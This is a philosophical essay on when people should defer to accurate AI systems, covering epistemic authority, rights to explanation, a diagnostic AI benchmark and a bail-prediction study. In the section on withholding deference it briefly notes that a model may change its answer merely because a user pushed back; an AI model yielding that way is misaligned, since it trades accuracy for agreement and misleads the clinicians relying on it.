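Philosophers had objected to preemption before anyone applied it to AI. Jennifer Lackey thinks it is never the right response to an authority. Jäger and Katherine Dormandy accept that it may sometimes be appropriate, for instance when a person knows nothing about the subject and the authority is highly reliable.

One objection is that authorities do not know everything. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a long flight that would cross a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to take another route at 5,500 feet, and left without giving a reason. Bocheński obeyed. The instructor knew the route by heart, but he does not seem to have asked why his student had chosen that altitude. Lange thinks the problem is worse with AI because a system's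 success can lead users to assume that it already accounts for their reasons. That assumption is often clearly false when the model receives only an image.

Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann defend preemption with the case of an astronomer who predicts that a comet will be visible without a telescope. A layperson looks up on a clear night and sees nothing. They agree that the layperson may rely on this observation, but only because anyone can now check the question by looking, which puts it outside the astronomer's area of authority. Jäger replies that the astronomer would then, oddly, also lose authority if the layperson did see the comet. His reply seems right. A simpler explanation is that the astronomer is still an authority on comets and the layperson has new evidence.

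Lackey's best-known objection concerns people who grow up among terrorists or white supremacists. They may sincerely judge that the leaders around them are the best guides to the truth, and under preemption they should then set aside any doubts. Jäger answers that such leaders are not more reliable, so they are not authorities under any definition that requires them to be. He admits that this doesn't help people who have picked the wrong leaders. Lange argues that AI can make the mistake harder to discover, since AI systems can influence what people see and do not hesitate or show doubt as a human expert might. This argument fits a chatbot or a news feed better than a model that reads scans. The claim about doubt is also too strong, because many classifiers output a probability and language models often write out doubts and reasons, though those can mislead as well.

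Under preemption, a physician who reads a scan as abnormal, and then learns that the model has flagged it, would have to stop basing the belief on their own reading. Dormandy argues that this leaves the belief with weaker support, because two independent reasons usually support a claim better than one. The rise from 90 to 97 percent when the model and the person agree is an example. Defenders of preemption answer that the authority has probably considered the person's reasons already, so adding them counts them twice. The second table shows how much this overlap matters. Agreement adds a lot when errors are independent and little or nothing when they are mostly shared.

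If the model's and physician's errors are independent, the physician's dissent should lower anyone's confidence in the model from 90 percent to 69. This also counts against the view that reasons against a true authority's verdict lose their force because the authority has presumably seen and rejected them.

Lange adds that a human authority can usually offer reasons to replace the ones a person gives up, while an opaque model returns only an answer. A physician who only wants the right answer for this scan will get it more often by deferring to the model, but one who wants to understand the case, so as to explain it to the patient or do better next time, may well be worse off. Jäger observes that good teachers usually want pupils to see where their own reasons went wrong, rather than drop them and copy the answer.

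### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the standard example of when to ignore a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90 percent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then someone learns that the professor has just broken a leg. No sensible person would stick with the formula, because it was built on ordinary facts about people and their habits, and broken legs are too rare to have been included.

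The example works because the fact is easy to check, nearly settles the question, and isn't already reflected in the formula. Most facts that people treat as broken legs lack at least one of these features. A parole officer may think a prisoner is unusually sincere, for example, but sincerity is hard to verify and may have little to do with reoffending. The formula may also capture part of it already through the prisoner's record in custody. Every case has something particular about it, so anyone looking for a reason to make an exception will usually find one. Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned in their 1989 review that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula tend to find too many exceptions.

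Overruling the model because of a few imagined broken legs can cancel out the benefit of overruling it for real ones. In the example with independent errors, suppose that two of the eight cases in which the person is right and the model wrong involve a real broken leg. Overruling the model in both raises the number of correct decisions to 92. In the other 24 disagreements, the person is right only six times. If the person also sees a broken leg in eight of those, and chooses them no better than chance, two of these overrulings will be right and six wrong. The total then falls to 88, below the 90 the person would get by never overruling the model.

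A language model that reads the whole medical record may find the broken leg by itself, and if it doesn't, the physician can type it in and ask again. Goldberg's formula for psychosis had no way to use such a fact, but anyone could see that it used only five scales. With an opaque model that takes in thousands of details, a physician may not know whether it has already accounted for a fact that seems important. Opacity therefore makes it harder to know when to overrule the model, which matters even to someone who cares only about accuracy.

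### Whether an accurate model is an authority

Some philosophers think the debate about preemption wrongly assumes that accuracy can make a model an authority. In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Andrea Ferrario, Alberto Termine and Alessandro Facchini argue that expertise requires understanding and certain intellectual abilities, and that AI systems have neither. They deny that people are obliged to rely on a system's predictions just because it is highly accurate. According to the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication*, a short notice about the paper, they allow AI at most a weak form of authority in certain contexts. But they think that a person who successfully makes a system part of their own thinking forms a "hybrid" with it, which can be both an expert and an authority.

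If the model's answers are right, its lack of understanding doesn't seem to matter for the narrow question of whether a scan is abnormal. Understanding matters more in unusual cases, which the model's record may not cover. A dermatologist who knows why asymmetry suggests melanoma may notice that a particular mole is asymmetrical because of an old scar. The accuracy of the person and model together also needs to be measured separately. The person who overruled the model in a random half of their disagreements did worse with it than the model did alone. Much of the argument therefore depends on whether the person and model work together successfully.

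Some bioethicists raise a similar objection about medicine. They trace physicians' authority to the scientific method behind their practice, which looks for causes. Medical AI finds statistical correlations, so on this view it should remain one of the physician's tools, at least until medicine finds a way to reconcile the two approaches. This objection is more convincing for treatment than for diagnosis. A shadow on a scan can be good evidence of a tumour without causing it. But a physician choosing a treatment needs to know what will happen if the patient receives it, and the pneumonia network shows how a true correlation can mislead people about that. Even then, a randomised trial could establish that patients do better when physicians follow a model, without anyone knowing why. London makes this point about aspirin and lithium.

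Rico Hauswald argued in 2025 that AI systems can be authorities. Much as with human experts, the people who consult these systems know less, cannot follow the reasoning, and accept the answer. But on the usual definition, an authority must know or understand things, which requires beliefs, and AI systems may not have any. In *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, Mizrahi (2025) lists the options Hauswald sees: deny that the systems are authorities, grant that they have beliefs, or change the definition. Hauswald changes the definition, so that deferring to a system means taking its outputs as signs of the truth strong enough to justify adopting the belief they suggest.

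Mizrahi objects that language models cannot take responsibility for their output, and so do not deserve the respect owed to an authority. That matters to a patient who wants someone to be accountable for a mistake, but it doesn't make the model's reading of a scan less likely to be correct. He also argues that if these models are "bullshit machines", their outputs are not reliable signs of the truth. A good record on a particular task would show that a model's outputs are reliable for that task.

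Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that Hauswald's definition of an authority is too broad. A tree's rings are a reliable sign of its age, so they would be an authority too. That does stretch the word, but anyone who guesses that a tree is 80 years old and then counts 120 rings should still give up the guess. Bell's more practical objection is that a new definition will not help anyone choose between two systems that disagree. He suggests treating a system like a human witness and asking what people already ask about experts, such as how often it has been right, whether others agree with it, and what might bias it.

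Calling a model an authority does not settle how much weight to give it. According to Jäger, Hauswald himself rejects preemption, the idea that an authority's word is a reason to disregard other evidence. The philosopher Arnon Keren makes preemption part of the definition of an authority. Pozzi and colleagues adopt Keren's definition and conclude that it is a mistake to settle disagreements by asking whether the physician or the system is the authority, because a system's output usually has to be combined with other facts about the patient. They make an exception for systems whose output can stand alone, such as those that detect eye disease in people with diabetes.

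### When to withhold deference

As an alternative to preemption, Lange proposes a rule based on a version of the total evidence view. Under this rule, users should defer to the system by default, but withhold or reconsider deference if the question falls outside the area in which the system has been validated, if there is evidence of systematic bias or repeated errors, if a comparably reliable person or system disagrees, or if they have a reason of their own that the system plausibly did not consider.

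In ordinary cases, this rule comes very close to preemption. Suppose the physician and the model look at the same scan, of a kind on which the model has done well in tests, and the physician sees nothing wrong with it. There is no sign of bias, and nobody else has looked. The physician is less reliable than the model, so their disagreement doesn't count as disagreement from a comparable source, and they have no information that the model lacks. Under the rule they should defer, as they would under preemption.

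Preemptionists also allow exceptions. Zagzebski says that patients should stop treating their doctor as an authority if the doctor tells them to take 4,000 pills. Grundmann lets laypeople reject a supposed authority's claim when other authorities disagree, when the reasoning contains a logical mistake, or when the claim conflicts with what other fields have established. A preemptionist could accept most of Lange's conditions as ways to find out that a system is not an authority on the question.

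The two views differ mainly over the condition about new reasons, which is also the hardest to apply. A physician who has met the patient nearly always knows something the model plausibly did not consider. The condition permits all the exceptions Meehl warned about if any such fact is enough, but it will seldom apply if the fact must be as decisive as a broken leg. Lange says users can give the system the new information and ask for an updated assessment, or weigh their own reasoning against its conclusion. Asking again is often the better first step, although the model's track record may not cover answers it gives after a user has objected, and the model may change its answer because the user pushed.

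Lange also claims that following his account would keep physicians in practice, because they have to stay alert for exceptions. That is a good reason for them to read scans before seeing the model's answer, but not for believing the less likely answer about a particular patient.

The rule covers only whether to believe a claim, not how confident to be, so it leaves out the clearest advantage of weighing the evidence. A physician could accept the model's verdict in all 26 disagreements and still treat those patients differently from the ones on whom both agreed, by ordering another test or waiting a week before operating. Lange's general idea that the output is one reason among others allows for this, and is better in this respect than the rule he draws from it.

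He thinks few current systems meet the standards for deference, which include sustained accuracy, continuing checks and a way for users to notice when an exception applies. Medical imaging systems come closest. Physicians who overrule such a system should also meet a standard, since overruling it improves the results only if they are right more than half the time when they do so. They can find this out only if the hospital records each time they overrule the system and what later happens to the patient.

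## The case that people are owed reasons however accurate the model is

Someone who loses a job may have a complaint if nobody can tell them why, even when the decision was correct. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2022) gives the example of IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify ineffective teachers and help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and its details were secret, and teachers could find no one to explain why their colleagues had lost their jobs. One teacher, Sarah Bax, asked how officials could justify judging people by a measure they could not explain.

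Officials might answer that the model picks out poor teachers more accurately than head teachers do. They would then be judging a procedure by its results, as in Rawls's imperfect procedural justice. On this view, courts should let the accused have a lawyer because lawyers help courts reach the right result more often.

Denise Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie reply that a procedure must also treat people properly. Buijsman quotes their view that defendants must have the chance to speak and present evidence "even if this is not necessary to reach the right result". Suppose the evidence is so strong that nothing a defendant says could change the verdict. If only results mattered, the court could skip the defence to save time. Meyerson and Mackenzie would say that this wrongs the defendant, guilty or not. Their view is called relational because it concerns the relationship between the court and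 the defendant.

A right to be heard differs from a right to reasons, but it is of little use without them. Defendants who do not know the charge can speak at length without answering it.

### Speaking up and planning ahead

Vredenburgh's argument rests on "informed self-advocacy", the ability to look after one's own interests within an institution. People do this when they tell decision-makers what the rules should take into account, plan around the rules, or get a mistake corrected.

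1. People have a strong interest in informed self-advocacy when an institution has power over them and they cannot reasonably avoid it.
2. Opaque decisions threaten that interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives.
4. Institutions can give explanations at a cost that nobody could reasonably reject.
5. So people have a right to explanations from these institutions.

Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to answer the objection that the third premise is false because auditors can find unfair treatment without explaining anything to anyone. Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them, although he was qualified. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family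 and would not have known that the score gave them grounds to complain. Similarly, a woman who learns that an employer rejected her over her credit score needs to know why the score counted, because she may not know that the employer treats it as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful one.

The Behm case supports free legal help at least as well as it supports explanations, since his father managed without an explanation. Vredenburgh wants people to have both, and proposes free access to experts who can explain decisions and argue on their behalf, as caseworkers do for people claiming welfare.

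The burden stays tolerable because the institution only has to state the main rules, say why they are appropriate, and tell people what generally leads to the result they want. It does not have to explain everything inside the model. For some models, a summary simple enough to understand will be partly false. Vredenburgh would forbid such a model if it imposes serious harms or withholds things people are entitled to, and leaves them no way to learn how to comply. Rougher explanations may be enough for benefits such as jobs, as long as all applicants are equally well placed to use them. The right does not cover low-stakes decisions. According to MINT Research's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg accept that explanations are sometimes important but reject a general right to them, which they think is often unnecessary, unfeasible or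 poorly targeted.

Part of Vredenburgh's case gets weaker as models improve, because people have fewer mistakes to put right, but people still need to plan however accurate the model is. Vaassen's *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) isolates this need with an imaginary system, GOV-1, which uses a questionnaire to select candidates for all government jobs. No other system or team of people chooses better candidates. GOV-1 is fair, rejected applicants can have a different system reconsider them, and the government answers for any mistakes. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers. A student who wants a government job cannot tell whether to work for higher grades or spend a term abroad, and may already have made a mistake by leaving the student union to take an extra maths course.

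1. Being able to shape one's life according to one's own goals has moral weight.
2. To do that, people need to know how their choices affect life-changing decisions.
3. An opaque system hides this from them, even if it is accurate, fair and open to challenge.
4. So there is a moral reason to make such systems transparent to the people they affect.

It would be enough for the student to know the patterns that hold for most applicants, for example that people without a degree almost never get in. The student doesn't need to know how GOV-1 works internally. Researchers can look for such patterns by changing the answers and recording how the result changes.

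Vaassen admits that publishing the patterns has drawbacks. If students learn that GOV-1 favours members of debating clubs, many will join only to improve their chances, and membership will become a weaker sign of who can argue well. Even an excellent record may then no longer hold, because the model's accuracy was measured when nobody knew what it rewarded. The argument also applies only to decisions that people can prepare for, as students can by choosing different courses, so it doesn't cover the reading of a patient's scan.

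### What a physician owes a patient

Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, offers an argument that does cover the patient.

1. Physicians must give care that is effective and that respects patients' dignity and autonomy.
2. Such care requires being able to explain a diagnosis or a recommended treatment.
3. A physician who simply passes on an opaque model's answer cannot explain it.
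4. So physicians should not use opaque models in this way.

Most of the support for the second premise concerns what happens after the diagnosis. Some patients refuse to believe bad news until someone explains it, and delay treatment as a result. Patients whose drug has side effects are more likely to keep taking it if they know why they need it. A patient choosing between a longer life and a less painful one needs to know why the physician recommends one treatment over another.

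These are largely claims about results, and researchers could test them. If patients whose physician relied on an opaque model stuck to their treatment just as often as other patients and lived longer, the premise would lose much of its support. That would leave the claim about dignity, which is that patients who ask why they received a diagnosis deserve an informative answer.

Chan allows two exceptions. Patients who are desperately ill and have little to lose may agree to an opaque model's recommendation, much as they might agree to an experimental drug. Physicians may also use a model as a "co-pilot", the way writers use a spellchecker, accepting its suggestions only after confirming them independently.

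How much accuracy this rule loses depends on what physicians can confirm. In the example of 100 scans, the model caught three abnormal scans that the physician missed. If the physician looks again and can now see the abnormalities, or a biopsy finds them, the rule loses no accuracy. If the physician still sees nothing and orders no further test, three sick patients go home. Chan thinks physicians could justifiably keep to their own judgement after consulting a colleague, but also suggests telling the patient about the disagreement and letting them decide. The second option is better because it tells the patient that a system with a good record disagrees with their physician, which is the one reason certain to be available.

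The objection Chan takes most seriously is London's point that physicians prescribe lithium without knowing how it works. Chan replies that a physician who prescribes lithium still knows which facts about the patient led to the choice, and can look up who took part in the trials and how many got better. With an opaque model, the physician knows only the recommendation and perhaps a probability. This difference is real for a model that proposes an untried treatment by combining thousands of details, but much smaller for a model that reads scans and has been through a good trial, because the physician can look up who took part in that trial too.

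*Epistemic (in)justice, social identity and the Black Box problem in patient care* raises a related worry about paternalism, or deciding for patients what is good for them. If accuracy alone determines whether to use a model, medicine may only have moved this power from the physician to the machine. The paper proposes letting patients decide whether and how AI is used in their care.

### Power that people can check

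Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, starts from power, which he defines as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same to you. AI can concentrate this power. For example, the head of the company that makes COMPAS could influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions by telling its engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. Previously, no single person could do this without going through legislatures or courts.

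1. People who govern others in matters with high stakes must use their power for good ends, follow proper procedures, and have the right to hold that power.
2. Members of the community must be able to find out whether the procedures are proper and whether those in power have a right to it.
3. When decisions depend on computer systems, they can find this out only if those in power can explain how the decisions come about.
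4. So those in power must be able to explain them, even when the decisions are good.

To support the second premise, Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 litter constables through a secret computer system and keeps no record of the choice. When a constable orders a passer-by to pick up litter, neither can show that the constable has any authority. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables authority. One could instead say that they have authority and cannot prove it, but either way the passer-by has little reason to obey.

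Lazar thinks explanations should cover the rules a system applies, the data behind it, whether a trivial change in the input would have reversed the decision, and who is responsible for it. Reasonably competent citizens should be able to understand these explanations, but they do not need the technical details of the model. Those in power do not have to explain every decision as long as they could do so on request. They owe explanations mainly to the political community. Lazar thinks a person who receives a justified decision often has no valid complaint about how officials reached it, although everyone else does.

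Lazar argues that the reasoning of people who care only about accuracy would also excuse a wise and kind dictator. Citizens would still have good reason to overthrow such a ruler, because he is a dictator. Lazar accepts that people may prefer an unexplained treatment that works better. In medicine, researchers can test a treatment in trials, and patients often have good reason to trust their doctors, who also want them to get well. A defendant and a prosecutor, however, do not want the same thing, and if a judge detains someone because of a risk score, nobody can learn what that person would have done if released.

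Lazar goes too far in saying that nobody could conceivably run a randomised trial in this setting. A court system could choose at random which judges see the scores, then compare crime and detention rates. This would show whether the scores help overall, but not whether a particular detained defendant was dangerous. His argument is strongest for courts, welfare offices and large online platforms, and weaker for a hospital that reads scans, since a hospital hardly governs its patients.

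### Two procedures with the same results

Suppose two banks receive the same 1,000 loan applications and make the same decisions, 50 of them wrong. The first bank gives every refused applicant the true reason, and the second gives none. The two banks are equally accurate, so if applicants at the second bank have lost anything, accuracy does not measure it.

Applicants refused by the silent bank have probably lost a good deal. An applicant at the bank that gives reasons learns that her debts were too high, pays off a credit card and gets a loan the next year. Her counterpart at the silent bank guesses that his credit history was too short and spends the year waiting for it to grow. One of the 50 people whom the banks got wrong might also spot an error and have it corrected, but only at the bank that gives reasons. People who care only about results can accept all of this, because these are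 also results, though they come after the decision and are not included in the model's accuracy score.

We can test whether reasons matter apart from their effects by making the later results identical as well. Suppose none of the refused applicants would have acted on the reasons or appealed. Vaassen's argument is then much weaker, since he claims only that transparency is useful for autonomy, and here nobody uses it. Vredenburgh could still say that applicants at the bank that gives no reasons lack an ability that matters, even though they would not have exercised it. People do value abilities they don't plan to use. For example, someone who never intends to leave the country would still object to losing their passport.

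Lazar illustrates what a whole community loses with a person who makes every decision by horoscope and, by luck, does very well. He thinks this person directs their own life less than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. That seems correct, but luck makes the example more persuasive than it should be, because a well-tested model does not succeed by luck. A closer comparison is someone who always follows a good financial adviser without asking why. They may be less independent than they could be, but few people would say the adviser has wronged them. However, they chose the adviser and can leave, while the refused applicants did not choose the model.

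So the complaint has some merit even when nothing else differs, and it is more serious when the decision is forced on people and the stakes are high. A prisoner who never hears why a court convicted him has a much stronger complaint than someone who never hears why a shop refused him a store card. But if the silent bank made only 30 mistakes, 20 people would be better off there, and none of these philosophers says how many extra mistakes are worth accepting to give everyone reasons.

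### Whether people do any better

People often cannot give the true reasons for their decisions either. A manager may reject a candidate because he unconsciously dislikes her accent, and sincerely write that she lacked experience. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence that much human decision-making has such problems, and argue that AI is little worse in some respects and better in others. They suspect that critics overestimate how transparent people are, and so hold AI to an unrealistically high standard. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, whose research Young (2022) reports, similarly think people object to opaque algorithms partly because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

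In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill divides the objection to demanding more transparent AI into two premises: that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that if so, the demand is a mistake. Hill rejects the second premise. It does look doubtful, because the right response to two opaque decision-makers might be to demand more transparency from both. Courts already ask judges to publish reasons, partly because nobody can see into a judge's mind.

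Published reasons are useful even if they did not cause the decision. An appeal court can check whether they support the verdict, and a lawyer in the next case can ask the judge to apply them again. Lazar replies to the objection similarly, arguing that officials can show which procedure they followed, what evidence they used and whether they treated like cases alike, without analysing their private motives. An institution can do much of this for a model too. But if a bank invents a plausible reason for each refusal while its model relies on other grounds, the next applicant who meets the stated requirement may still be refused.

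In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh defend the double standard, arguing that algorithms should be more transparent than people in two kinds of situation. One of their concerns is that humans may be unable to understand why an algorithm treats different cases differently. There are other reasons for a higher standard. People know roughly what leads other people to make mistakes, such as tiredness or prejudice, and can look out for it, but they know much less about what will make a neural network fail. And if many employers use the same model, it can shut the same person out of jobs at all of them, whereas one biased manager affects one department.

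None of this shows that a model needs to be more transparent than a person in every case. Vaassen applies the same standard to both, since a hiring committee that hides what it is looking for does the same damage as GOV-1. The physical details of the committee members' brains and the numbers inside the network are equally irrelevant to this argument.

### Explaining the decision instead of the model

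Buijsman argues that even people who care only about results should want explanations, because people who receive an unexplained output often follow it when they should not, or ignore it when they should follow it. Experiments have produced mixed evidence on whether explanations help with this, which he attributes to the poor quality of current explanations.

His other reason is that people need explanations to correct mistakes that surface later. A claimant who doesn't know a model's reasoning can still correct a wrong date of birth, but cannot dispute the reasoning. Developers also need to know what went wrong. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, it was easy to guess that the moon's colour and shape had caused the error. Many errors have less obvious causes, and engineers who cannot find them may retrain the model without fixing the problem.

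Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still produces better results despite these difficulties, people who care only about results have no argument against it. This makes his first argument a prediction about how opaque systems will perform in practice, which a good trial of a particular system could refute. He therefore also relies on the arguments about autonomy and legitimacy, which do not depend on such a trial.

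But he doesn't think they require a ban on opaque models, even though nobody can yet explain these models properly. People need an explanation of the final decision. If the model does a different job from the person who decides, that person may be able to explain the decision without mentioning the model.

One of his examples is a health insurer that uses a model to screen claims. Suppose the model gives 700 out of 1,000 claims a high score. The insurer pays those automatically and checks a sample to make sure the model is still accurate. The other 300 go to employees, who are told only that the cases are complicated and get no help from the model. They pay 200 and reject 100. The 700 people who were paid automatically have nothing to contest, and everyone whose claim was rejected had it examined by a person who can give reasons and listen to objections.

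This works well for the claimants, but the explanation is incomplete. Suppose an employee rejects a claim because the policy excludes the treatment. The insurer may have paid another customer for the same treatment that morning because the model approved the claim. The reason for the rejection is true, but it doesn't explain why the insurer treated the two customers differently, and only the model's workings could explain that. The employees may also guess that a claim reached them because the model rated it as doubtful. And if the model is better than they are at recognising invalid claims, the insurer gives up that advantage whenever it rejects a claim.

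The other example is a tool for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would most reduce the uncertainty, whereas an ordinary prediction model would give the patient's risk of sepsis and leave the physician to accept or reject it. The physician orders the tests, reads the results and makes the diagnosis. If the patient asks the reason for the diagnosis, the physician can explain it with a blood test she understands, without having to explain why the tool suggested that test. This is close to Chan's co-pilot, except that the tool is built to help the physician confirm a diagnosis.

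A physician can use test results to explain a diagnosis, but the results don't show why nobody ordered a different test. If the tool that chooses the tests leaves out the one that would have revealed the illness, the physician may clearly explain a wrong diagnosis. Buijsman assumes that physicians will stay skilled at choosing tests, and notes that they will at least keep practising how to interpret them. Their skill at choosing tests is less certain to last, because the tool takes over that task.

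Neither design suits every decision. The insurer can let a model approve claims because approval harms no claimant. If a court let a model release low-risk defendants and left the rest to judges, everyone in detention would have a judge's reasons. But if someone the model had released attacked another person, the victim would have a serious complaint, and no one could explain the release to them. Scarce goods raise a similar problem. If a university has 100 places and a model fills 80 of them, an admissions officer can explain who got the other 20, but can't tell rejected applicants why they didn't get one of the 80.

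The sepsis design works only when there is a test that a person can understand and enough time to run it. A hospital can often do a biopsy when a model flags a scan, but a court has no test for a crime that a defendant has not yet committed. If a model predicts reoffending better than judges do, the court must either rely on a prediction it cannot explain or give up the extra accuracy.

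## What a finding of superior accuracy does and does not show

In October 2026 *Science* published a comparison of physicians with Microsoft's diagnostic AI system, MAI-DxO. An earlier version of the system supplied some of the evidence for the proposal to let AI practise without a physician. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that on 304 hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*, the system named the expected diagnosis 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for physicians working with textbooks and online references. It also reports that on a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent.

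The test used simulated consultations, and no patients took part. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), which describes the earlier version, explains how the test works. Each consultation is based on a published case and begins with two or three sentences about the patient. The physician or AI system can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper has the whole case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. If someone orders a test that the patient's real doctors never ran, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was a dead end.

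A second language model grades each diagnosis, and counts it as correct if the patient's treatment would have been largely the same. This scoring looks sound, because physicians who independently graded 112 of the diagnoses disagreed with the model on only five, and in four of those they thought it had been too strict.

MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes an existing language model act as a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, for example, and another argues against the leading one. Syzov (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI outperforms doctors' diagnosis in complex cases*, a Ukrainian news report, notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.9 percent on the hard cases with a short, simple prompt. The panel raised that score by about four points and cut the estimated cost per case by about $3,000. On the emergency cases, it made little difference to accuracy or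 cost. Most of the system's advantage over the physicians therefore comes from the underlying model.

The 2026 study is fairer to physicians than the 2025 one because it also tested them with access to references. In 2025, the 21 physicians averaged 19.9 percent and the best of them reached 41, while the system scored between 80 and 85.5 percent depending on its settings. The researchers had barred the physicians from using search engines so that they couldn't look up the published answers. *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) criticised the bold claims that others based on these figures. In the 2026 study, physicians scored 22 percent without references and 36 percent with them. The system was still a little over twice as accurate as physicians with references. On the emergency cases, which are the most relevant to an ordinary hospital, it was 1.7 times as accurate as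 physicians, which is still a large advantage.

The study did not compare the system with specialists or with teams, who would normally handle cases this hard. The physicians in the 2025 version were all generalists. Nori and colleagues say it is unrealistic to expect any one doctor to master the full range of cases, and they ask whether the system should be compared with an individual physician or a whole hospital. Microsoft titled its own announcement *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), and according to Syzov the company defines medical superintelligence as outperforming the strongest human-led health systems at every stage of care, which is a much higher standard than outperforming generalists who work alone.

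The simulation also skips part of the consultation, because the gatekeeper answers MAI-DxO's questions accurately and in clinical language, which patients often don't. MAI-DxO does have to choose those questions, whereas older tests give the model all the facts at once. Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, fairly criticised those older tests in KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), saying, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." The simulation also ends with a diagnosis, so it cannot show whether anyone would have got better treatment.

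Even within diagnosis, the result depends on which step the researchers score. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study in which Arya Rao and colleagues found that language models were highly accurate at the final diagnosis but worse at the differential diagnosis, the list of diseases that might explain the symptoms. A physician needs that list early, when the urgent task is to rule out immediately life-threatening conditions.

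### Errors that cost different amounts

An accuracy score gives every error the same weight. Suppose a doctor and a model each assess the same 1,000 people, of whom 100 are ill. The doctor has a sensitivity of 95 percent and a specificity of 85 percent, and so misses 5 ill people and wrongly flags 135 healthy ones. The model has a sensitivity of 70 percent and a specificity of 97 percent, and so misses 30 ill people and wrongly flags 27 healthy ones. The model is more accurate, at 94.3 percent to the doctor's 86 percent, even though it misses six times as many ill people.

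| | Ill people missed | False alarms | Total errors | Cost if a miss counts as 20 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 5 | 135 | 140 | 235 |
| Model | 30 | 27 | 57 | 627 |

The model is right about 94 percent of the people and the doctor about 86 percent. But if missing an illness is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the doctor's errors do as much harm as 235 false alarms, and the model's do as much as 627. The model misses 25 more ill people than the doctor and raises 108 fewer false alarms, so the doctor does less harm whenever a miss is more than about 4.3 times as bad as a false alarm. Most patients would probably put the ratio far above that for a cancer that kills people if doctors find it late, though it might be lower for a harmless rash.

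A supporter of the model could reasonably object that its cut-off is in the wrong place. Most models produce a score, and the hospital chooses how high it must be for the model to flag a patient. Lowering the cut-off would catch more illness and raise more false alarms, and the model might then catch more illness than the doctor with fewer false alarms. A fair comparison therefore has to set the cut-off according to how much harm each kind of error does, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show whether anyone did that.

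Which of the two is more accurate also depends on how many of the patients are ill. If 500 of the 1,000 people were ill, the doctor would make 100 errors and the model 165, so the doctor would be more accurate even though neither had changed. With these figures, the doctor becomes more accurate than the model once more than about a third of the people are ill.

This is a particular problem for tests built from published cases. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of the people in their 304 cases was healthy or had only a minor complaint, so they could not measure false positives. A system that diagnoses rare diseases too readily would do well on such cases, but would also recommend brain scans for people with ordinary headaches. The emergency cases in the 2026 study partly address this problem, but even these, according to KSL, come from a database of emergency room admissions.

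### Outcomes that nobody sees

Lazar points out that nobody can learn what a jailed defendant would have done if released. This makes predictions about such defendants hard to check. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, addresses this problem in a study of about 758,000 New York City defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. The researchers trained a model to predict this risk from facts such as the current charge and the criminal record, but not race.

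Judges had released about 74 percent of the defendants, and the researchers knew the outcomes only for those. Jailed defendants with similar records might have behaved differently, because judges see things that are not in the records. Suppose judges release young defendants only when a relative comes to the hearing, and these defendants nearly always return to court. A model trained without data on the relatives would predict that young defendants return, and would recommend releasing all of them.

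The researchers worked around this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges, who receive cases more or less by chance. The most lenient fifth of judges released 83 percent of their defendants. Because the outcomes for this released group were known, the researchers used the model to choose which of them to jail until the jailing rate matched that of stricter judges. The strictest fifth jailed 13 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth and had 18.7 percent fewer failures to appear in court. With the same increase in jailing, the model's choices would have cut failures by 32.9 percent. The model could have matched the strict judges' 18.7 percent reduction by jailing only 6.3 percentage points more defendants.

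The study's best-known figures are larger but less secure. In a simulation, the model could cut failures to appear by 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jail 41.9 percent fewer people without more failures to appear. The simulation released some people whom the judges had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved. They tested how wrong these estimates could be before the gains disappeared and found the gains fairly robust, but the gains are still estimates. Judges released nearly half of the defendants whom the model put in the riskiest 1 percent, and 56 percent of those released failed to appear, a finding that does not depend on estimating how jailed defendants would have behaved.

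Black defendants would have made up a slightly higher share of the people jailed under the simulated model than under the judges, at about 60 percent against 57. The model still cut failures by 24.6 percent when the researchers made it keep the judges' racial mix, and by 23 percent when they made it release every racial group at the same rate. So a court could have had most of the benefit without widening the racial gap, but only if someone had added a requirement like these.

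This is much better evidence than a raw accuracy score, and it supports using the model for the purpose New York law set. It doesn't show that failure to appear is the only outcome that matters. Kleinberg and colleagues checked other outcomes, including violent crime, and found gains in those too, but a judge may also care whether a defendant will lose a job or custody of a child. Some models predict the wrong thing, such as arrests instead of crimes.

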